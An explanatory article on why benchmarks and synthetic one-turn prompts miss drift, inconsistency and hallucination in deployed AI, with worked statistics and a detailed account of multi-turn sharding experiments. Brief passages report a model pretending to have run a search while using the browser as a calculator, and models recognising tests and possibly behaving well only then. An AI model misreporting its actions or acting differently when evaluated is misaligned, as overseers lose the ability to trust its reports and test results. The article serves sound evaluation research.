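# Why benchmarks and synthetic prompts can miss drift, inconsistency and hallucination in deployed AI

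## How AI systems are tested, and what is different in use

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue any text it is given. Coding assistants, customer-service agents and chatbots such as ChatGPT all combine such a model with other software. Before a model is released, it is tested, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way so that people can compare models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, says that automated benchmarks are common and especially useful to organisations short of time or expertise, but that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

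Real use differs from testing because people hold long conversations, return the next day to a product that has stored facts about them, and rely on software that its maker may change overnight. Some users find that the product's behaviour drifts, its answers contradict each other, or it makes things up. How well a benchmark can detect these faults depends on what happens in the test and what the product adds to the model.

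### One benchmark question, from prompt to score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and described each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A made-up example of such a problem is "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?"

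A script puts the question into a prompt (the text sent to the model), perhaps with an instruction to finish with a number. It sends the prompt through an API, a channel by which one program makes requests of another. The call is stateless, meaning that it carries no earlier conversation and no stored information about a user. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) describes sending each question separately in this way as nearly universal practice.

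The model writes one reply. The script extracts the final number, compares it with the stored answer, 22, and records a 1 for a match or a 0 for anything else. A reply that ends in "twenty-two" may score 0 if the script looks only for digits. The script then sends the next question without any of the text about the baker. At the end it averages the marks, so 150 correct answers out of 200 give a score of 75%.

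Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the score. When replies are too open-ended for that, a second language model, called a model grader, can label or score them; 17.1% of the benchmarks used one. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters because people read the average score either as accuracy on the fixed questions or as accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces statistical methods for evaluators, separates the two, and a model can do noticeably better on one than on the other.

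### One request through a deployed product

A customer might ask a rail company's chat assistant, "Can I still get my money back for Thursday?" The model could not answer this as a stateless call, because it would not know which company, ticket or Thursday the customer meant. The product supplies these details by building a much longer prompt around the question.

The system prompt comes first, followed by the earlier turns. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company wrote and the customer normally does not see. It might give the assistant's name and the subjects to decline. A turn is one message and its reply, and a session is all the turns that share a history. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software resends the conversation each time. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe a chatbot service they ran in which every request included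 the whole conversation so far.

The product may also add user memory, which is information about the user from earlier sessions or other activity. Wang and colleagues cite ChatGPT's store of user memories and Gemini's use of search history as examples. For the rail customer, this might be a note about a discount card. The software may then search the company's documents and add a paragraph of refund policy to the prompt. The model may also call a tool, in this case to look up the booking, and the software adds the result to the prompt.

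All of this has to fit into the context window, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once. When a long session exceeds that limit, some of the text has to be dropped. According to *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025), if the oldest text is dropped, the system behaves as though the early instructions had never existed, no error message appears, and the user sees what looks like an abrupt change of personality or goal.

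The software also chooses the model and its settings. It may switch to a weaker model to save money, which Vinay lists among the causes of worse answers that trigger no alert. One setting, the temperature, controls how much chance enters the choice of each next piece of text, which is one reason the same prompt can produce different replies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, lists cloud servers, graphics processors, tools and classifiers (programs that sort text, for instance to block harmful replies) among the parts around a model. The customer sees only the reply this system produces, "Yes, until noon on Wednesday."

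Testers could imitate much of this. History, memory and retrieved documents reach the model as text in a prompt, and a tester who had the same text could send it. Outside researchers mostly do not have this text, which is why Wang and colleagues ask companies to provide anonymised or synthetic user profiles and to be open about how their products personalise answers.

### Where the two differ

| | Typical benchmark run | Deployed product |
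|---|---|---|
| Author of the prompt | A researcher, an examiner or a model | A user with a purpose of their own |
| Length of session | One turn | Anything from one turn to a very long session |
| Memory | None | Often facts or activity from earlier sessions |
| Surrounding software | A script and an API | System prompt, retrieval, tools, filters, choice of model |
| Date | The day of the test | Every day until the product closes |
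| Clues that it is a test | Often present, such as exam-style wording | Usually few |

The middle column describes the common case, but there are many exceptions, including in who writes the prompts. Bean and colleagues found that 43.3% of benchmarks included items their makers wrote by hand, 42.6% reused items from older benchmarks and 31.2% included items that language models had generated (many used more than one source). Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most benchmarks therefore rely on exam questions or on synthetic prompts, which are test inputs written by a researcher or a model rather than sent by a real user. The purpose a question was written for also affects its content. For example, as Bean and colleagues note, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a good score on it would not predict performance on larger numbers.

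Some benchmarks do use real users' prompts. *Prosa* (2026) describes Arena-Hard-Auto, with 500 prompts from the logs of a public site for comparing chatbots, and WildBench, whose tasks come from real conversations. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) recommends combining users' questions with expert-written ones, because users rarely ask about some of the situations that experts want to probe, and a set made only of polished expert questions will miss important failures. Synthetic prompts fill the remaining gaps and supply matched pairs for controlled comparisons.

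WildBench draws on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations that several studies reuse. Between April 2023 and May 2024, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to the release of their transcripts, and published 1,039,785 conversations. The service required no account, so the collection is poorly suited to studying the effects of user memory, and its models are now old. A larger release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in its later traffic and uses only data from before September 2024 to avoid traffic that was not really conversation.

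WildChat gives a rough idea of how one-turn tests differ from real use. About 41% of its conversations have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten. Most conversations are therefore a single question and answer, like a benchmark item. But most turns belong to longer conversations. Subtracting the first turn of each conversation from the total of 2,639,415 shows that about 61% of turns followed an earlier one. A test that presents each prompt on its own therefore omits the earlier conversation that preceded most of the model's replies.

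Longer tests also exist, and *One Battle After Another* (2025) groups them by method. Some give the model a finished conversation and score only its answer to the last message. This makes the comparison fair, but the model's own earlier replies cannot affect where the conversation goes. Others use a fixed script of user messages, but people have to write the scripts, and models become over-fitted to them over time. A third kind uses a language model to simulate the user, and these conversations can go off course in uncontrolled ways.

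Wang and colleagues found that the same prompt can get different answers through a stateless call and through a logged-in account. On the last row of the table, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

### The faults, and a change that is not a fault

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. If the rail company's policy allows refunds until 48 hours before departure and the assistant says 24, the reply is clearly a hallucination, but other cases depend on the definition. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) separates faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. A reply can be faithful but false if the software retrieves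 an outdated policy and the assistant repeats it correctly. It can also be true but unsupported, as when the policy doesn't mention seat reservations and the assistant guesses right. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the word's meaning widened from unfaithful text to untrue text in general. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that the choice of definition directly affects what a benchmark measures, so two published hallucination rates may not be comparable.

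Inconsistency means giving different answers, at about the same time, to the same request or to requests with the same meaning. For example, two customers with identical tickets might ask about a refund within a minute of each other, and one is told yes and the other no. An average score can hide this. In an example from NIST, a group of models scored roughly 83% on average on two reasoning tasks, but their results on the same question varied more when judging whether logical arguments were valid than when solving word problems about simple tables.

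If the assistant tells every customer, every day, that dogs travel free when they need a ticket, comparing its answers with one another will not reveal the error. Detecting this hallucination requires comparing the answers with the truth. A benchmark with an answer key makes that possible, but correct answers are often harder to come by in live use. The practitioners whom Rao and colleagues consulted named the lack of reliable correct answers as a barrier to monitoring deployed systems.

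Within-session drift is a change in a system's behaviour as one conversation or task grows longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) distinguishes "context drift", the loss or corruption of information within a conversation, from "alignment drift", a departure from intended policies or values. If a customer asks in the first message for all prices in euros, and the assistant complies for twenty turns and then switches to pounds, that would be context drift. An assistant that correctly declines to waive a fee at the start, but offers to waive it after an hour of pleading, may show alignment drift even if it has lost no information from the conversation.

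Drift over time is a change in how a deployed system answers the same inputs from one date to another. Suppose a company sends its assistant the same refund question twenty times every Monday. In March nearly all the replies mention the cancellation fee, but after an update in June hardly any do. A single reply from each month could differ by chance, so the company needs several samples on each date to distinguish drift from inconsistency, which is chance variation on a single day. Vinay's term "behaviour drift" covers both chance variation and undocumented changes to a system.

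A change in what users ask for, one form of what Vinay calls "data drift", is different from all four faults. Suppose the assistant gets 2% of refund questions wrong and 20% of questions about compensation for delays. While compensation makes up 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 2.9%. If a strike pushes that share to 50%, the error rate rises to 11%. Customers could reasonably report that the assistant had got worse, even though its answer to any given question would be no better or worse than before. Someone who watches only the total number of complaints cannot tell this change from the four faults, but a fixed set of test questions separates them easily because the questions stay the same.

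### What "seen only in deployment" can mean

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that test results before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. Rao and colleagues go further, writing that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that "cannot account for real-world dynamics". Still, a fault that appears only in deployment may have been impossible to find earlier, or nobody may have tested for it. Nobody had tested for the forgotten euros, which a thirty-turn test would have caught. No test in March could have measured the effect of the June update, but repeating the March test in June could have. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is harder to classify, because a more realistic test might or might not expose it.

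*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) offers a way to make the question precise. It treats the difference between performance in deployment and performance on the benchmark as a sum of terms, one for each assumption that the benchmark makes about use:

R(deployment) − R(benchmark) ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

Each Γ is the part of the gap that comes from one assumption. Suppose the rail assistant answers 95% of test questions correctly and 85% of customers' questions. A tester might put customers' own wording into the test and see accuracy fall by 3 points, then by 5 more with longer sessions, and by the last 2 with user memory added. The figures could differ in another order if, say, long sessions reduce accuracy only when the wording is vague. The sum is therefore an approximation, useful for ranking the assumptions that most need a test. When every assumption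 holds, the gap is close to zero, and the paper proposes evaluation in stages to check them before release. Those stages check only the assumptions on the tester's list, so when a developer says a fault "passed our tests", the relevant assumption may never have been on the list.

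## What a fixed set of test prompts can detect in principle

A test with too few prompts can miss a fault even when it covers the right kind of request. Its average score can be misleading if it mixes easy and hard requests in different proportions from real use, or if it gives a false answer the same score as "I don't know". A tester can work out the size of these effects before sending any prompts.

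### The chance of seeing a rare fault

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of replies, and a tester sends n prompts that resemble real requests. Each reply avoids the fault with probability 1 − p. If the replies are independent of one another, all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This fault occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns. At that rate, a 1,000-prompt test has about a 30% chance of showing the fault at least once (1 − 0.999648¹⁰⁰⁰). A service that handles a million turns a day would produce it about 352 times a day.

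To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, the tester needs enough prompts, n, that (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05, where p is the chance that any one prompt triggers the fault. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm, or about 8,500 prompts when p is about 0.035%. When p is small, n is about 3 ÷ p, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give a matching figure of a 95% chance that 100,000 samples will show a fault whose rate is about 0.003%.

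By the same shortcut, if 1,000 prompts produce no fault, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3 ÷ 1,000, or 300 per 100,000. The calculator fault occurred at less than an eighth of that rate. These calculations assume that the grader catches every fault. If it catches only 80% of them, the tester has to replace p with 0.8p and needs about 10,600 prompts instead of 8,500.

The formula also applies only if each prompt is a fresh draw from real use, which is not true of a fixed benchmark. Suppose the rail company's assistant invents a rule only when a customer combines two discount cards, as happens in 35.2 of every 100,000 requests. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts with no such request will never reveal the fault, even if the developer runs it every night for a year. If the fault could instead occur on any request with a probability of 0.0352%, nine runs of the same 1,000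 prompts would give a 95% chance of revealing it at least once.

Real faults probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewordings of a harmful request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A test with one wording of each request could therefore miss a fault that another wording triggers often.

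### The mix of requests

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of requests, as in the rail strike example. With two types of request, it is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the shares of the two types and a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies on them. Suppose the rail assistant gets 95% of timetable questions right but only 60% of refund questions. If the benchmark has 90% timetable questions and 10% refund questions, the score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If customers ask equal numbers of both, the assistant's accuracy for them is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%.

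The mix can even change which version looks better. Suppose the developer has a new version that is slightly worse on timetables and much better on refunds:

| | Timetable questions | Refund questions | Benchmark average (90:10) | Customers' average (50:50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| New version | 92% | 75% | 90.3% | 83.5% |

A developer who went by the benchmark average would keep the old version, and customers would get six more wrong answers in every hundred.

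A developer who knows the real mix can correct this without new prompts by averaging the same results with the customers' weights, but the corrected figure is less precise. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, only 100 are about refunds, so the reweighted average has a 95% margin of error of almost 5 points either way. With 500 questions of each type, the margin would be a little over 2 points. Reweighting cannot help with a type of request that the benchmark leaves out. The weights also go out of date. Sheahan and Carroll found that older public conversations gave the worst predictions where current use had moved furthest from them.

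### Errors that accumulate over a session

If every turn has a 1% chance of an error, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a 50-turn session is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%. A system that scores 99% on a one-turn benchmark could therefore make a mistake in about two in five 50-turn sessions.

Errors within a session are often not independent, because the turns share a user, a subject and a history. How this changes the 39.5% depends on the kind of dependence. These made-up cases all concern 50-turn sessions:

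| How errors arise | Sessions with at least one error | Average errors per session |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance on every turn, independently | 39.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% chance per turn in a tenth of sessions, none in the rest | 9.9% | 0.5 |
| 1% chance per turn until the first error, 10% afterwards | 39.5% | 1.4 |
| Chance rises steadily from 1% on the first turn to 3% on the last | 64% | 1.0 |

In the second row, most customers ask about things the assistant handles perfectly and a few ask about something it does not understand. The errors are therefore concentrated in far fewer sessions, with about five in each. In the third row, the assistant builds on its own mistake. For example, it gives the wrong departure time, then uses it to work out the wrong connection and the wrong refund deadline. The share of sessions with an error stays the same, because nothing changes until the first error, but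 the number of errors nearly triples. The last row shows within-session drift, for which the calculation that assumes independence is too optimistic.

A one-turn benchmark whose questions matched the customers' opening messages would give 99% in every row. The tester has to run whole sessions to tell the cases apart, and has to count sessions as well as turns. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much grouping can matter with DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Models tend to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. Allowing for this tripled the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average). Since the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, DROP was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. Similarly, a thousand turns from twenty long sessions may reveal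 much less than a thousand turns from separate sessions.

### How many questions it takes to notice a change

Detecting drift over time means comparing two scores, and both contain chance error. Suppose accuracy falls from a = 90% to b = 87% after an update. If the developer tests each version on its own random set of questions, the number of questions needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

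The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, counting both apparent rises and falls. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (80% power). The terms a(1 − a) and b(1 − b) measure how much marks of 0 and 1 vary from question to question. With these numbers, n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,770 questions per version.

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many questions. With 200 questions per version, a developer could reliably notice a fall from 90% only if it were about 10 points or more. The company that sent its assistant one refund question twenty times every Monday could reliably notice only a fall of roughly 36 points or more.

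Putting the same questions to both versions helps a lot. Some questions are easy for both versions and some are hard for both, and these reveal nothing about the difference. Only the questions on which the versions get different marks matter. If d is the share of such questions, the formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (a − b)²] ÷ (a − b)²

Suppose that on 6% of questions only the old version is right, and on 3% only the new version is right. Then d = 0.09, and n = 7.85 × 0.0891 ÷ 0.0009, or about 780 questions. In a similar example from Miller, where scores vary continuously and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the number further, but it cannot remove the random variation that comes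 from which questions the test contains.

Frequent testing also raises the risk of false alarms. A developer who makes 52 independent weekly comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changed.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one mark for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability c of being right, guessing scores c marks on average and admitting ignorance scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever c is above zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove this and argue that it helps explain why hallucinations persist.

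Two hypothetical models can each reliably answer 70 of a benchmark's 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses at all 30, gets 6 right, and scores 76. The benchmark ranks the second model higher even though it made 24 false statements and the first made none.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Under the rubric of the tenth, WildBench, such a reply might still score below a fair answer containing some hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument published in Nature, gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly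 higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

The proposed remedy is to subtract marks for wrong answers and state the penalty in the prompt. If the tester wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above t, the penalty should be L = t ÷ (1 − t). A guess with chance c of being right then scores c − (1 − c)L on average, which is positive only when c is above t. For t = 50%, 75% and 90%, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 marks. With a penalty of 3, the careful model in the example still scores 70, while the guesser falls to 76 − 3 × 24 = 4.

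Kalai and colleagues tried scoring with stated penalties for wrong answers on SimpleQA, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if the two replies disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the penalties were stated, the method raised every model's score at every penalty. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

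A penalty may not help if a model cannot tell when it is unsure. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably" or "I think". Given one right and one wrong answer, choosing the one with more hedging would identify the wrong one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But these figures cover only doubt that models express without being asked, and the experiment with paired answers shows that a tester can get a more useful signal by other means. Training models to respond to a stated penalty has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt in which the model did not learn to behave differently for different targets, and proposes a method intended to fix this.

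Human ratings can also reward guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate replies during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and models learn from those ratings. Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect a model that has completed only this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. So although it is well established that ordinary scoring favours guessing, it is much less clear how far hallucination would fall if every benchmark changed its scoring.

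Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, so no single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. A biography may contain twenty claims, and a single mark for the whole text doesn't show which are true and which are false. Marking each part separately is also difficult. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it is unclear what "correct" or "confident" means for the intermediate steps of a reply. Some errors also depend on facts outside the prompt, such as when a user who asks about phones means landlines but gets an answer about mobiles. A benchmark could at least report right answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess as three separate figures, which would show the 24 false statements without anyone having to agree on a penalty.

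### Estimating rare faults from a smaller test

A tester would need about 30 million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10 million replies. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate rare risks from far fewer prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their method relies on the fact that a prompt that gets a good reply once may still have a small chance of getting a bad one the next time.

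Jones and colleagues first measure the chance of a bad reply to each test prompt, either by sampling many replies or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular bad reply. They then look at how quickly that chance rises among the riskiest prompts. For example, the riskiest prompt in 100 might typically have a 10⁻⁴ (0.01%) chance of a bad reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 a 10⁻³ (0.1%) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. They assume that it keeps shrinking by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. The next two sizes are then 2.25 and 1.69, so the riskiest prompt in 10,000 would have a chance of about 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

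The formula for a single rate p also has a version for prompts with different risks, p₁, p₂ and so on:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If three prompts have a 0.1%, 1% and 10% risk of producing a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.9, or about 11%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the 10% prompt, which is why the method focuses on the riskiest prompts.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a fault that will appear every day from one that will appear once in a decade, but a forecast of ten cases a day could mean one or a hundred.

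The forecasts also depend on the test prompts having the same mix as real requests. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the mix changes, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests. Language models wrote the prompts. The behaviours studied were giving dangerous instructions and making choices such as seeking power, so the results do not show directly that the method works for hallucination.

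Most of the misuse experiments also tracked the probability of one bad reply that the researchers had picked by hand, although a model could express the same thing in many ways. Angell and colleagues address this by altering a model so that it misbehaves more often, then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model writes a certain bad reply 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. It also worked for hallucination, in a test of two small models on 20 leading questions. It requires access to a model's internals, which outside testers do not have for most commercial products.

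### Faults that nobody has described

All of these calculations assume that someone has already described the fault. Without a description, a grader doesn't know what to look for and a tester has no value of p to use in the formula.

Williams and colleagues wanted to rule out any new kind of misbehaviour above a certain rate in real traffic. They had a sample of about 700,000 turns and assumed that their automated audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind with a rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times on average in such a sample, and at least ten times with 99.5% probability. They could therefore be 95% confident of noticing every new kind at that rate, even if there were as many as ten.

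The arithmetic is sound, but an auditor still has to recognise the tenth case as a fault. A search that is really a sum can look like an ordinary search, and a made-up refund rule can look like a real one. The same problem remains with a larger sample, even though it supplies more examples of both.

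## Experiments that spread the same task over a longer conversation

To test whether a model gets worse as a conversation goes on, researchers give it a task with a known answer in one message, give it the same task again over several turns, and compare the scores. They keep the task the same because people bring different tasks to long conversations, so a difference between one-turn benchmark scores and results from long conversations could come from the tasks instead of the length.

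### Cutting one task into pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and cut each into "shards", short pieces that together hold the same information. In one problem from GSM8K, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get 60. The five pieces are:

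- How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
- The fight is with his sister.
- He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
- He wants 60 in total.
- 2 melt every 15 minutes.

The first piece of each instruction always states the goal, and the others make sense in any order. A language model proposed how to split each instruction, and the researchers checked the splits by hand. They also gave models all the pieces at once, both in the original order and shuffled, and threw out any instruction whose score fell below 80% of the score for the original version.

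A simulated user (GPT-4o-mini) then talks to the tested model. It sees all the pieces, picks the one that best fits the conversation so far, and reveals at most one per turn. If the model asks how many snowballs Jay wants, the simulated user can answer 60. The software scores every reply that contains a full answer, and the conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out. Nobody tells the tested model that the information will arrive gradually. Laban and colleagues read several hundred of these conversations and found simulator errors in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

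There are five conditions. The scores below are averages for two models on the four tasks that have right or wrong answers.

| Condition | What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | All the pieces in one message, as a list | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | One piece per turn, then a last message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
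| Snowball | One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Sharding rewords the instruction and spreads it over several turns. The concatenated condition uses the new wording in a single turn. For GPT-4o, the rewording therefore lowered the score by about 2 points (93.0 to 90.9), and the gradual delivery lowered it by about another 32 (90.9 to 59.1).

Without the concatenated control, an experiment can get the effect of extra turns wrong. *SCB* (2026) applied the same method to models that listen and speak. GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% on the full instructions, 81.6% on the concatenated pieces and 76.6% on the sharded instructions. The new wording made the tasks easier, and spreading them over more turns lowered the score by 5 percentage points. Comparing only the full and sharded scores would have suggested that more turns helped.

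### How much the scores fell, and how unevenly

The main experiment covered 15 models and six tasks, with ten runs of each instruction in the full, concatenated and sharded conditions, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Laban and colleagues describe the overall result as a fall from about 90% to 65%. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the experiment:

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded |
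|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Solving maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Writing captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task, and strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones. Laban and colleagues also report an average loss of 39%, which is more than the 28% loss in a fall from 90 to 65 because they averaged the proportional losses on each task. GPT-4.1's fall from 26.5 to 13.3 on summaries, for example, counts as a loss of half. Averaged the same way, the concatenated scores were 95.1% of the full ones.

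A lower average could mean that a model can no longer solve certain problems, or that it solves them only some of the time. Laban and colleagues separate these with two measures, calculated from the ten scores for each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model averages 60% on ten problems. If it solves the same six in every run and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it instead solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

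Between the full and sharded conditions, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same sharded instruction differed by about 50 points. Both measures are quite coarse for tasks marked right or wrong. A problem solved in six runs out of ten gets the same aptitude as one solved in all ten, and aptitude falls only when the model fails almost every time. The small fall in aptitude therefore means only that the models could still solve most of the problems on a good run.

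The experiment found inconsistency as well as within-session drift. A test that repeated one-turn prompts would have missed much of the inconsistency, especially at a low temperature. Lowering the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Models are not perfectly repeatable at that setting, and a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

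### Why models lose track

Suppose the simulated user reveals the melting rate last. By the fourth turn the model knows that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and it can answer 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. Then it learns that 2 melt every 15 minutes, which is 8 an hour. Jay gains only 12 an hour, so the right answer is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours.

To reach the correct answer, the model has to drop its earlier answer and start again. A model that adjusts that answer instead might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and take another 1.2 hours to replace, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is wrong because more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

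Laban and colleagues offer four explanations for the losses, each based on patterns in the conversations:

- **Answering too early.** On the Python and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average. When the first attempt came in the last fifth, they scored 64.4.
- **Building on earlier attempts.** Answers grew longer with each attempt, and the last ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same tasks in a single turn. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer.
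- **Neglecting the middle of the conversation.** In the summary task, the user supplies new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations pointed to documents from that turn, and only 8% to those from the second or third.
- **Writing too much.** On five of the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than the runs with the longest. Long replies tend to contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with what the user said. This may be why two "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better than the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average.

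These are correlations, because the researchers did not control when models answered. Early answers may partly be a sign of a run that was already going badly. The recap condition is stronger evidence that the earlier conversation does harm. Its last message contains everything in the concatenated prompt, and the only difference is the conversation that came before. GPT-4o scored 76.6 with the recap and 90.9 with the concatenated prompt, so about 14 points of its loss cannot be due to missing information.

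Recap and snowball only partly closed the gap between full and sharded scores. Recap closed 44% of it for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o, but it is hard to use in practice because it requires knowing in advance which of a user's messages will be the last. Snowball avoids that problem but closed only 31% of the gap for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o.

Translation showed no loss when Laban and colleagues spread it over several turns. GPT-4o scored 35.9 when it received a ten-sentence German document all at once and 40.9 in the sharded version, which added two sentences at each turn. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed. New sentences do not make the earlier translation wrong, whereas the melting rate does make "3 hours" wrong. Having several turns is therefore not enough to cause the fault, which seems to require information that changes an answer the model has already begun to form.

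In that case, very few turns are enough to make a model less reliable. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, the researchers split each instruction into one to eight pieces. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with only two pieces, and splitting the instruction further made little difference.

### Newer models and rival explanations

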